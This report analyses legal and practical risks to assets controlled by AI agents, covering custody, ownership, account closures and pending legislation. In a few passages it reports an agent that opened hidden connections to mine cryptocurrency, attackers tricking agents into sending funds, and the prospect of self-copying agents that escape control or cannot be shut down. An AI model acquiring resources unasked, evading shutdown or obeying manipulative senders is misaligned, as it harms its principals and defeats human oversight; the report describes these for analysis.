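# Freezing, seizure and expropriation risk for assets controlled by AI systems

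## How an AI system comes to control assets without owning them

An AI system can control money if it holds the password to an account or the cryptographic key to a blockchain address. It can then pay suppliers, trade shares or send tokens, in some set-ups without a person approving each step. The law does not treat the system as an owner, so it cannot sue a bank that closes its account or contest a court order in its own name. The security of the assets therefore depends on which people and companies can block or take them, and which can go to court to get them back.

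Most of these systems are AI agents, which are programs that use outside tools to carry out multi-step tasks, usually with a large language model choosing the steps. Payment companies and cryptocurrency developers have worked since 2024 to let agents spend money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes products that let agents buy things over existing payment networks, and free software kits that give an agent a cryptocurrency wallet.

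Nearly all the assets that AI systems control today have a known person or company behind them. AI systems with a hidden backer, or none, raise harder questions, but their documented holdings are small so far.

### Control and ownership

Suppose a small bakery lets an AI agent order its flour, and the baker gives the agent the login to an account with $5,000 in it. The agent has control, the practical ability to move an asset, whether or not the law recognises any right to it. The baker has ownership, a right to the asset that a court will protect, and legal standing, the capacity to bring or defend a claim in court in one's own name.

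If the bank blocks the account by mistake, the baker can demand the money and sue for it if necessary, while the agent can retry the payment or draft a letter for the baker to sign. If the baker changes the password, the agent immediately loses control of the account, and no court would consider that a wrong. The baker is the agent's principal, meaning the person or company that an AI system acts for and that is legally responsible for it.

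### Accounts, keys and tokens

The bakery has a custodial account, which means that a bank, exchange or payment firm holds the asset and owes it to the customer. Every payment runs through the firm's systems, so the firm can refuse it. The same is true of cryptocurrency on an exchange, because the exchange keeps the keys while the customer sees a balance. Marino and Juels explain that governments require financial institutions to identify their customers, and use those institutions to monitor payments, halt them and freeze accounts.

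Cryptocurrency held outside an exchange is recorded on a blockchain, a ledger of balances and transfers that many independent computers copy and keep in agreement, with no central company to process payments. Each balance sits at an address, and moving it requires a signature made with that address's private key, a secret number. The computers check that the signature is valid, but not who signed or whether the signer is human, so a program can use a blockchain on the same terms as a person.

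Whoever holds the signing key to a blockchain asset controls it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls signing power a bearer asset, similar to a banknote, and contrasts it with the limited, revocable permissions that ordinary web services grant. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), an academic consortium, goes further and equates owning a bitcoin with being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. A court deciding who owns the bitcoin would want additional information that the ledger has no place to record.

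Self-custody means holding the private key oneself, with no bank or exchange in between. The term can mislead when applied to an AI system, because the key is data on a computer that somebody runs. This report calls that party the host. A host that can read the machine's memory can make a copy of the key that works as well as the original.

Blockchain transfers are also irreversible, whereas a bank can often reverse a payment to the wrong person. Marino and Juels give the example of Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous agent that mistakenly sent someone cryptocurrency tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

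An agent's control can be partial. Algithami distinguishes delegated execution, where the agent acts within permissions that someone else has set, from autonomous signing, where the agent itself authorises the transfer. Developers can also split signing power so that each transfer needs several parties. An AI that "has a wallet" may therefore have anything from a small allowance to sole control of a fortune, so an assessor has to establish how much control it has.

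A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold its own balance and pay it out automatically when someone calls the right function. In most cases nobody, including the person who wrote it, can change the code after launch. A principal might use a smart contract to cap an agent's daily spending.

A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Most are issued by companies. Agents need a stable unit for small payments, and Allen and colleagues find that the new payment protocols for agents overwhelmingly use stablecoins such as Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT. An agent that keeps its own key can hold a stablecoin balance without a bank, but it still depends on the issuer, which can freeze the tokens.

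### Four ways to lose an asset

An AI system, or the principal behind it, can lose the use of an asset in four ways.

A freeze stops an asset from being moved but leaves it nominally in place. If a bank freezes a bakery's $5,000, the money still shows in the account, and the bank may lift the freeze a week later. In a seizure, the state takes the asset. Forfeiture, the legal transfer of title, can follow, and until it does the former holder may still have a claim.

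In this report, expropriation means taking an asset from its holder without payment, whether the taker is a state or a private party with power over the asset. The report treats private expropriation separately because it requires no action by a public authority. For example, an exchange can keep a customer's balance, or a host can copy the key from a machine it rents out and use it to empty the address. Theft is committed by an outsider who has no such power at the start and who steals the key or tricks the agent into paying. An attacker tricked the agent AIxbt in this way into sending about $100,000 in cryptocurrency.

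These differences determine what can be done afterwards. When an asset is frozen or seized, an identifiable party holds it, and the owner can appeal to that party. After a private expropriation, there is usually somebody to sue, if the victim has legal standing. After a theft from a self-custody address, there may be no one to sue and no way to reverse the transfer. One event can also lead to another, as when a freeze holds an asset in place until the state seizes it.

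A principal who takes back money from an AI system does not, in law, freeze, seize or expropriate it. For example, a baker who empties an account that an AI system manages has only moved the baker's own money. The withdrawal still counts as a loss when assessing how long the AI will keep control, and the principal can easily make it.

### Three cases

The rest of the report sorts AI-controlled assets by who stands behind the AI.

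- Case A: an AI acting for a known principal. The bakery's agent belongs here, and so does a trading program that a brokerage customer has switched on.
- Case B: an AI whose principal is hidden or disputed. Somebody set the system up and expects to gain from it, but the address carries no name, or two parties each say that the system works for them.
- Case C: an AI with no principal anyone can find. Its developers may have cut it loose on purpose, it may have escaped their control, or the company that ran it may have dissolved and left it running.

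Cases B and C can be hard to tell apart from outside. An investigator can see the amounts and dates of transactions at a blockchain address, but these look the same whether the owner is hidden or absent. Marino and Juels add that it may be hard to tell whether the activity comes from an AI or a human. In practice, investigators will often label something case C because they searched for an owner and failed to find one.

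### Truth Terminal

The best-known example of a wealthy AI is Truth Terminal (also called Terminal of Truths). Andy Ayrey, an independent researcher, built it by further training Llama 70b, an open language model, on his conversations with another model, and let it post on X. Lazar (2024) recounts what followed in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. In October 2024, an unidentified person created a joke token, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), inspired by a mock religion the account had been promoting. A user asked the account for a wallet address to send it some GOAT, and it replied with one.

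It ended up with about 1.93 million GOAT. When the price reached $0.52 on October 20, the holding passed $1 million in value. The next day the price fell as low as $0.21 because traders had seen a spelling mistake and concluded that a human was writing the posts. At that price, the holding was worth roughly $400,000. By October 25 the price was back near $0.70.

Truth Terminal is case A. In the terms set out above, the "first AI millionaire" neither owned nor controlled the assets attributed to it. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that Ayrey disclosed during the sell-off that he controlled the wallet and planned to move it to a legal entity. People had tried to talk the AI into sending them its tokens, but Lazar points out that this was useless because it could act only through Ayrey. Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*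 introduces Ayrey as the AI's "human operator".

ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) reported that in January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to manage the project's intellectual property and wallet assets. He described it as a short-term solution and said the eventual goal was an autonomous entity. For now, the foundation replaces Ayrey as the known principal.

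### How common each case is

Almost all the assets that anyone has counted fall under Case A. The largest documented pool is at Robinhood, a US brokerage, which reported nearly 100,000 accounts for trading by AI agents in July 2026, with over $100 million in custody, or a little over $1,000 an account. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) cites the company's figures. Each account is a custodial account that a customer opened with a regulated firm.

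AI systems control smaller sums on blockchains, and it is doubtful how autonomously they act. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026), a study by researchers from IC3, Stanford, the investment firm Pantera Capital and the blockchain company Ava Labs, surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that carried an AI label. The researchers then picked 10 representative projects from those that claim to invest. Only three of the 10 were actively trading pooled funds. Many gave no clear evidence that an AI was executing trades.

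Interviews with the teams behind two leading platforms supported this. More than 17,000 agents had launched on one of the platforms, Virtuals Protocol, by September 2025, but its team said most made only basic connections to outside services and few were advanced enough to execute trades by themselves.

The study also looked at 10 agents with public treasuries, the wallets that hold a project's funds. Their peak holdings add up to about $27 million, of which ai16z accounts for $23 million. Reports of a multi-billion-dollar AI agent economy usually refer to the market value of the tokens that speculators trade in an agent's name, rather than to treasury holdings. Vader AI's token was worth $142.6 million at its peak, while its treasury never held more than $27,470. Truth Terminal's treasury was down to $17,485 by November 2025, though falling prices, sales and transfers to other wallets could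 each explain part of the decline.

A public wallet shows that a transfer took place but not whether a model or a person initiated it, so the study could not verify autonomy even for public accounts. Its trading data stop in November 2025, and models have become far more capable since, so low-cost autonomous trading may be more common now than the study suggests.

Greater autonomy would not by itself take an agent out of case A. Allen and colleagues warn that people often mistake automation for freedom from human control. A wallet lets an agent transact without human sign-off, but whoever administers the servers can still switch the agent off.

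No one has counted the agents in case B, and the existing research was unlikely to find them. All 10 representative projects in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* had identifiable teams or were decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that govern shared funds by votes recorded on a blockchain. But a search that begins with projects advertised to investors will tend to find those with identifiable promoters, and would miss an anonymous operator running a trading agent from an unlabelled address. DAOs are also borderline, because the group may be well known while its voters are identified only by their addresses. A dispute over who speaks for a DAO could move its agent from case A to case B. The Virtuals team told the researchers that agents do better when their developers identify themselves, because buyers take it as a sign of commitment, and this incentive holds down the number of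 agents in case B.

Case C remains close to hypothetical, since no publicly documented holding of any size appears to fit it. The nearest incidents have a known operator. Marino and Juels describe one in which researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told the agent to acquire assets, but Alibaba was running it and could stop it.

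The tools for case C are partly in place. Developers can already run agents on decentralised networks of protected hardware, where no single company operates the whole network. Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for systems that nobody can shut down, and they treat them as a threat to prepare for. As of August 2026, the tests they cite, which used earlier models, showed that models could copy themselves on the same machine but could not yet complete every step of spreading to outside computers. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. They also note that the length of task an agent can finish alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the absence of case C today is weak evidence about whether it will appear in the next few years.

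## Whose property it is, and who can go to court for it

In case A, the principal owns the assets that the AI system controls. In cases B and C, the assets may have no owner, or one whom nobody can identify. An assessor needs to find the owner because ownership determines who can go to court if a bank, a thief or a government takes the asset, and whose creditors can claim it to pay a debt. A clear owner therefore makes an asset easier to defend but also easier for creditors to reach.

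### Contracts that software makes

Two US statutes cover the contracts through which AI agents earn and spend money: the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN) and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing its actions at the time. The term covers simple ordering scripts as well as language models.

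Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. Under E-SIGN, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent took part, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. If the bakery's agent orders 500 kg of flour, the baker owes the price even without having seen the order.

The word "agent" is misleading here. A human agent, such as an estate agent, is a person with their own rights and duties. The official comments to UETA describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Only persons can be parties to the contract, and the statutory definition of a person covers individuals, companies, trusts, public bodies and other legal entities but does not mention software. If the mill fails to deliver, the baker can sue, but the agent has no claim.

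UETA also gives the baker little help if the baker's own agent makes a mistake. A person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can sometimes cancel the transaction, but a person whose own agent made the error must rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which usually provides relief only if the other side knew or should have known of the error, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair.

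In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, judges applied similar principles to software trading on its own. In 2017 a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led the trading program of a customer, B2C2, to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and later argued in court that they were void for mistake. To decide this, the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, because the program could only follow its instructions. They ruled in 2019 and 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract. The trial judge added that the law might develop differently for machines that could be said to have a mind of their own. The drafters of UETA had also foreseen programs that act autonomously, and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

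E-SIGN's attribution condition matters most in case C. If an AI's actions can't be attributed to any person, a firm that rents computing power to it may have no enforceable contract, and the AI has no way to recover a prepayment if the firm cuts it off.

### The capacity to own property

US courts have not had to decide whether software can own money. The nearest authority is a copyright case, Judge Millett's opinion in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register a picture and listed his program, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld the refusal.

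Part of the court's reasoning concerns property. Under the Copyright Act, a copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists. Because a copyright is a property right, the author must be able to own property at that moment. The court assumed that machines cannot own property and concluded from this that they cannot be authors.

The opinion is therefore good evidence of what judges assume about software, but weak authority on the question itself. The property argument is one of seven that Millett draws from the text of the Act. Others are that machines have no heirs and no legal capacity to sign, and that the Act presumes computer programs have owners. She adds that none of these is necessary for authorship. Married women in the nineteenth century, for example, wrote books that qualified for copyrights they could not legally own. The law firm Knobbe Martens reports that the Supreme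 Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal, so the ruling stands.

Thaler had also argued that he owned the copyright as the machine's employer. The Copyright Office's review board answered that he and the machine had no contract, and the trial court added that the machine never had a copyright to pass on. The same logic applies to a principal's money. The baker does not get the money from the agent, and must either have owned it all along or received it directly from a customer.

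The comparison with copyright is limited because anyone may copy a picture that has no author, and so no copyright, but only one transfer of an ownerless bitcoin can succeed. The bitcoin still exists on the ledger, and whoever gets the key can take it and exclude everyone else.

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things one can physically possess, and rights one can enforce in court, such as a debt. Cryptocurrency fits neither category, but the High Court treated bitcoin as property in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019). Parliament confirmed this approach in the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, in force since 2 December 2025. *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the Act's single substantive provision allows a thing, including a digital one, to be the object of property rights even if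 it belongs to neither traditional category.

The Act leaves the courts to decide which assets qualify and has no rule on who can own them. It therefore gives an AI system in London no new capacity to own bitcoin, though it does give the system's principal a firmer right to sue over a theft. According to a guide by Mishcon de Reya, the remedies include injunctions that stop a wrongdoer from moving stolen assets and claims that follow the assets to later holders. The firm also notes that if a business becomes insolvent, its cryptocurrency goes into the pool for its creditors. That would include coins in a wallet that the business had given to an AI.

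### The argument that the key holder is the owner

Many people in cryptocurrency believe that whoever has the private key owns the coins. On this view, a court that denies ownership to an AI with sole control of a wallet is ignoring an obvious fact. Even Mishcon de Reya describes ownership of cryptocurrency as "tied to control" of the key, in explaining that the asset can exist separately from any particular person.

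The argument is right about control. A judge can declare that the baker owns a bitcoin, but moving it still requires a signature made with the private key. If only the AI has that key, and nobody can compel the AI to sign or get access to the machine it runs on, the baker's ownership has no practical use.

Control of an asset does not amount to ownership when the asset is taken against the holder's will. A thief who copies the private key to someone's coins has full control of them, and if control were ownership, the theft would be lawful as soon as it happened. An AI and its host may also each have a copy of the key, so having the key does not settle which of them should have the coins.

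Liu's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Legal Nature of Digital Assets* (2025), proposes a more careful test. It argues that a new property right in a digital asset should require both control and an intention to exercise that control on one's own behalf. The intention requirement separates an owner from an employee who looks after the company's keys. An AI in case A would fail it because it controls the wallet for its principal. It is debatable whether any AI could meet it, though Millett writes that machines "do not intend anything".

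US commercial law goes furthest towards the key holder's view. The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, which many states have adopted, let a buyer keep certain digital assets, even against an earlier owner, if the buyer obtained control of them for value, in good faith and without notice of a rival claim. But this protection is only for persons, so an AI that buys stolen tokens could only pass the benefit to a principal.

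Unlike an AI, a human whose key is stolen can ask a court for an injunction or sue an exchange where the coins turn up. But Liu finds that English law leaves gaps in the protection of digital assets, and proposes a new remedy for owners when someone intentionally or recklessly impairs their use of an asset.

### Case A: the principal owns the asset

In case A, the usual rules clearly let the principal sue for the money, whether it is in a self-custody wallet or a custodial account, and let the principal's creditors reach it. If the baker owes a supplier $5,000 and loses in court, the supplier can seek payment from the account the agent uses to buy flour, and the agent's instructions or plans for that money have no legal weight.

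The assessor should check which person or company is the principal. If the bakery is a company, its creditors can reach the account, while the baker's personal creditors normally cannot. A foundation such as the one Ayrey announced for Truth Terminal creates a similar separation, because a properly established foundation can own assets and sue in its own name. A court may still undo a transfer to the foundation if the founder made it to keep assets away from existing creditors.

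When an agent trades with pooled deposits from many investors, the fund's terms determine whether the investors still own a share of the assets or only have a claim for repayment. Investors who only have a claim may have to compete with the operator's other creditors for repayment if the operator fails.

### Case B: the owner is hidden or disputed

People do not lose their property by being anonymous. A hidden principal who bought bitcoin honestly and gave an AI the key still fully owns it. But to sue if something goes wrong, the principal has to come forward and prove their connection to the bitcoin. That may alert creditors, tax authorities or the police, so some will prefer to lose the money.

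Someone making a claim against the assets does not need to know whom they are suing. In *AA v Persons Unknown*, an insurer that had paid a ransom in bitcoin obtained an injunction although it could not name the hackers. The court also let the insurer keep its identity from the public, but the judge knew who it was. A hidden principal could ask for similar treatment but would still have to tell the court who they were.

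Creditors can reach the asset only if they can link it to the person who owes them money. A hidden principal's creditors may not know the wallet exists. Their chances improve if the asset is in a custodial account, because the custodian has probably checked the customer's identity and a court can order it to disclose its records.

If two parties each say that the AI works for them, both can sue and the court decides. In the United States, a bank facing both claims can use a procedure called interpleader, in which it hands the money to the court and the claimants argue there over who gets it, so the AI loses access to the money long before the case is decided.

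It can also be unclear whether a DAO is a legal person. UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations body for international trade law, compared jurisdictions and found none that treats DAOs as an entirely new kind of legal person. Countries fit them into existing forms, most often limited liability companies, foundations or associations. A DAO registered as one of these can own the wallet that its agent uses.

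An unregistered DAO may be a partnership even if its members never meant to form one. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* cites *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, so people who hold voting tokens in a DAO could lose more than the agent's treasury if the agent causes a large loss.

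### Case C: abandoned, ownerless and unclaimed property

Case C is still largely hypothetical, and no court appears to have ruled on such a holding. Under existing doctrines, the answer depends on how the AI lost its principal and how it got the asset.

Suppose a developer deliberately gives up control of an AI, leaves it with $10,000 in bitcoin and destroys every copy of the key except the AI's. Under the common law, an owner abandons property by giving up possession with the intention of giving up title. Courts do not presume that intention, and a developer who keeps a backup key will struggle to prove it. The next person who takes possession of abandoned property and intends to keep it becomes its owner. The AI cannot be that person, so the bitcoin would remain ownerless until a human or a company got the key. A host that copied the key could then argue that it had lawfully acquired abandoned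 property rather than expropriated it.

The result is different if the AI escapes. The developer still owns any money the system took, because it never meant to give the money up, just as someone who drops a wallet still owns it. A finder of lost property has a better claim than everyone except the true owner. The developer could demand the money back from a host that had taken it, and the developer's creditors could claim it too.

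If the AI's principal was a company that has dissolved, who owns the assets depends on the country. In England, property the company still owned passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods, although former owners and creditors can often apply to restore the company within six years. In most US states, the company keeps title while somebody winds up its affairs. Whatever remains after paying creditors belongs to the shareholders, so an AI that keeps running after such a dissolution is probably controlling their money.

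US states also have unclaimed property laws, which require a business to hand a customer's money to the state once the customer has been out of contact for a set period, commonly three to five years. The state then keeps the money for the owner to claim. A 2016 revision of the model law expressly includes virtual currency. These laws could apply to an exchange account whose customer has disappeared and left an AI trading in it, though it is unclear whether the AI's trades would count as contact from the customer. The laws don't apply to assets in self-custody, because no business holds them and nobody has a duty to report them.

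Money that an AI earns after losing its principal is the hardest to place. Imagine that a stranger sends such an AI $100 in tokens for designing a logo. The stranger meant to part with the tokens, but the law recognises no recipient. There are at least three possible outcomes:

- The developer owns the tokens, by analogy with the rule that fruit belongs to the owner of the tree. The developer's creditors could then reach them.
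- The transfer fails and the stranger still owns them. A wallet with thousands of customers would have thousands of small claimants.
- The stranger has abandoned them, and they go to the first person who takes control.

The first outcome seems the most natural if the developer can be found and still owns the software. It is less convincing if the developer gave the software away years earlier. Stolen money is a simpler case because the victim generally still owns it, though the law protects good-faith buyers. It is also unclear which country's law applies, because identical copies of the ledger exist on computers around the world.

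If a government starts forfeiture proceedings, anyone with a claim to the asset can contest them. In case C, where the asset has no owner, there may be no one to do so.

### Where the law is moving

Several US states have passed laws to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. In 2022, Idaho barred granting personhood to AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. In 2023, North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person. Utah's House Bill 249, of 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. An entity that is not a legal person cannot hold title or sue, although these laws do not deal with property specifically.

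As introduced in September 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning or holding title to property, including land, intellectual property and financial accounts, and from serving as company directors or officers. It would attribute assets connected with an AI to the people or organisations responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. A Missouri bill from 2025, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has similar aims.

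These measures would change little in case A. The Ohio rule on attribution would matter more in case C, because it would assign the assets an owner where the common law may not. It could also lead to disputes over ownership, since different companies may have developed, deployed and operated the AI.

A ban on AI personhood does not necessarily stop an AI from running a company that owns assets. Shawn Bayern, a US law professor, argued in 2014 that a person could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that gives decisions to software, and then withdraw as the last member. The company would own the assets and have legal standing while the software controlled it. Many state laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so it is doubtful that the arrangement would last.

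Argentina is considering a more open version of this idea. President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to replace the 1972 companies law. Milei has described a new category of "non-human corporations" that AI agents or robots would operate, and Futurism quotes him as writing that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required". Such a company could sign contracts and hold assets.

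The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even the draft's most autonomous form, which resembles a DAO, needs a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The draft articles for this form also require that humans make up the administrative body and that the members who hold shares be identifiable. The company's assets answer for its debts and for harm that its software causes. The company would have legal personality, and the AI would be something it uses. An AI in case C could not meet these conditions by itself.

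The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the plan would remove the accountable human from a company's decisions. A reply on the website of Argentina's presidency argued that greater risks strengthen the case for legal personality, because it helps to identify the assets "attached (or attachable)" to an activity. That is a fair point about creditors, who would have a named company to sue and assets to claim. Other critics reply, according to The Next Web, that the threat of prosecution means little to an algorithm. Under the bill, the company could go to court over a wrongful freeze, but its creditors and the state would also find it easier to take what it owns.

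Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, presented the bill to a Senate committee in June (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until the government's allies revived the committee debate in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). It had not become law by 27 September, when *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (ABC Color, 2026) reported experts' warnings that it would make Argentina a "laboratory of artificial impunity".

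The table gives the position under current US and English law.

| Case | Owner | Who may sue | Who may take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: known principal | The principal | The principal | The principal's creditors; the state, on legal grounds |
| B: hidden principal | The hidden principal | The principal, after coming forward | Creditors and the state, if they can trace the asset |
| B: disputed principal | Whoever wins in court | Each claimant | The winner, then the winner's creditors |
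| C: dissolved company | In the US, usually the company, then its shareholders; in England, the Crown | Whoever winds up the company, or the Crown | The company's creditors, then its shareholders or the Crown |
| C: any other origin | Unsettled: the developer, the people who paid the AI, or the first person to take control | Anyone who can prove one of these claims | The same people and their creditors; victims of theft; the state |

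## Account closures by banks, exchanges and payment firms

A principal can lose the use of money in a custodial account even if nobody disputes their ownership. A bank owes a customer the balance under its account terms, which usually let it suspend or close the account. An exchange that keeps cryptocurrency for customers may owe them coins or hold coins that they still own, depending on its contract. The difference matters most if the exchange fails.

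Neither US nor UK law gives everyone a right to an account. *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, explains that firms can choose their customers on commercial and risk grounds. The nine largest banks and building societies must offer a basic account to eligible individuals who cannot get another, but they have no such duty to businesses. France gives residents a right to an account, and Belgium extends the right to businesses. An AI system is neither a resident nor a business, so it can benefit from these rights only through its principal.

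### How a closure unfolds

Closures often start with an automated alert or a periodic review, and can also follow a failed identity check. Among the 34 firms that gave the FCA data, by far the most common reasons for refusing, suspending or closing an account were inactivity and concerns about financial crime. An AI agent could set off an alert just by doing its job, for example by paying dozens of new suppliers overnight. Giving the agent the account login may itself break the contract. Coinbase's *Base Account and Base App Terms of Service*, which cover a wallet from the US cryptocurrency exchange, forbid customers to share their credentials with anyone.

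In the UK, a bank that suspects it is handling criminal money blocks payments and can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to move the money. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the money stays blocked for up to 31 more days, and a court can extend this. Banks and building societies made 32,821 such requests in 2024/25, according to the FCA. A human customer can send invoices or proof of where the money came from, though this may not shorten the wait.

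The law may also prevent the firm from explaining the closure. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported a suspicion about them, and in the UK it is a crime to give a warning that could harm an investigation. A customer who is given no reason cannot tell whether the cause was a suspicion of money laundering or a clerical error, and so does not know which facts to correct. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, UK rules generally require 90 days' notice of a closure and a specific reason, with exceptions for suspected serious crime.

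A firm that closes an account normally pays the balance, minus any debts the customer owes it, into another account in the customer's name. Closing the account does not entitle the firm to keep the money, but it may have to hold it if there is an investigation or a court order.

In the UK, individuals, small businesses and small charities whose accounts are closed can take an unresolved complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to reopen an account. The Ombudsman has upheld roughly a third of complaints across all financial products in recent years, though the rate for account closures may be quite different. US customers can complain to a regulator or sue for their balance, but they will struggle to challenge the closure itself if the contract allows it.

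At each step the firm deals with its customer, so an AI's position depends on whether a customer exists and will come forward.

| Step | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The principal can tell the firm about the agent beforehand | The named customer may be unable to explain the activity | Nobody can answer questions about the customer |
| Block | The agent can gather records for the principal to send | The principal must come forward to send them | The AI can send records, but the firm has no reason to accept them |
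| Silence | The principal can ask for reasons | The principal can ask after coming forward | The AI may see only failed payments |
| Balance | The principal gets it, and the AI loses control | The named customer gets it, or a court decides between rivals | The firm keeps it until an owner, a liquidator or the state claims it |
| Complaint | The principal can complain or sue | The principal can do so after proving a connection to the account | The AI cannot complain in its own name |

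### How often firms close accounts

The FCA does not routinely count all closures. Its longest series covers customer relationships that retail and wholesale banks ended mainly because of financial crime. FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) gives 453,230 for 2024/25, against 45,091 in 2016/17. Part of the rise comes from more complete reporting, because the FCA asked firms only for their best efforts at reporting in the first year. But the number has more than doubled since 2018/19, when it was 189,801.

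In a separate FCA count, banks and building societies ended 473,556 customer relationships in 2024/25 and refused 1,076,895, nearly triple the number refused in 2019/20. Refusals matter because a principal who loses one account has to find a firm willing to open another.

In the year to June 2023, the middle half of the firms in the FCA's review closed between 1% and 6.9% of their business accounts and between 0.2% and 3.4% of their personal accounts. They suspended between 0.05% and 1.8% of their business accounts. The FCA gave ranges because it considered the data too patchy for an average.

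The business figures imply a hazard rate (the expected number of losses of a given kind per year) of about 0.01 to 0.07. If the rate is constant, the chance that a firm closes a given business account within five years is between 5% and 30%. The risk is probably lower for an account in daily use, since the figures include dormant accounts, and could be higher for an account whose payments look unusual. None of the figures covers accounts used by AI agents separately. When an account is closed, the principal usually loses time and access but not the balance.

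The reasons firms record are not very reliable either. The 2023 review found no account closed over lawfully expressed political views. In the few cases firms had labelled that way, the cause was mostly the customer's behaviour, such as racist language towards staff. But Mondaq's *FCA update report on payment accounts and closures* notes that when the FCA followed up in September 2024, many firms found discrepancies in their data on why they had refused or closed accounts.

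### US "fair banking" policy since August 2025

The US government has treated political account closures as a major problem. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", telling regulators to stop banks from restricting customers' access to services because of their beliefs or lawful businesses. Its main target was "reputation risk", the idea that serving an unpopular customer could harm a bank.

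A joint rule from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took effect on 9 June 2026. It bars both agencies from penalising a bank over reputation risk. It also bars them from pushing a bank to close an account because of the customer's political or religious views, or solely because the customer is in a lawful but politically disfavoured business (Federal Register, 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in February 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Federal Reserve Requests Comments on Proposal to Remove Reputation Risk from Supervision* (2026). Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield* (2026), a law firm's overview, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has sent warning letters to payment networks and that a growing number of state fair-access laws are under consideration.

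In October 2026 the OCC published its review of nine large banks. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes some of the customers they rejected. PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to its conservative owners, and Capital One turned away both abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights group. The OCC admitted it could not measure how common such decisions were. *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) lists digital asset activities among the sectors that banks had restricted, the finding most relevant to AI agents with cryptocurrency wallets.

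Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, had dismissed the OCC's preliminary findings of December 2025. Banking Dive quotes his view that the banks' conduct was "100% legal" and that the OCC had found extra scrutiny but no refusals. The October cases do include refusals, which answers his second point. They do not settle whether the banks acted legally, because a bank can turn a customer away for a bad reason without breaking a law.

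The joint rule gives an AI's principal limited help. The two regulators can no longer press a bank to drop a company solely because its AI agents are politically unpopular. The bank can still decide on its own to refuse accounts run by software, and it can still refuse an account over suspected money laundering. The OCC accepts that reason but warns that banks may use it as a pretext, and it is considering further rule changes.

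### Wallets and payment products for AI agents

According to Allen and colleagues, one attraction of cryptocurrency payments for agents is that they avoid the "human-ownership model" of traditional finance. But the wallets that companies now sell for agents largely restore that model, because the customer is a person or company and the agent spends within limits the customer sets.

Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a wallet that an agent opens with an emailed one-time code. The agent can hold USDC, trade tokens and pay for services, but it never gets the private keys. According to *Agentic Wallets*, the keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure, and automatic screening blocks transactions that look high-risk.

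Coinbase's *Terms of Service* for Base, its own blockchain, allow only users who can legally enter into a binding contract, so an AI cannot sign up on its own behalf. A Base Account customer is responsible for all activity under the account, whether or not they know about it, so if an attacker tricks the customer's AI agent into making a payment, the customer bears the loss. Coinbase may suspend or end access "for any reason". The customer would not necessarily lose the coins, because a Base Account uses self-custody and a customer with a recovery key may be able to access them through other software.

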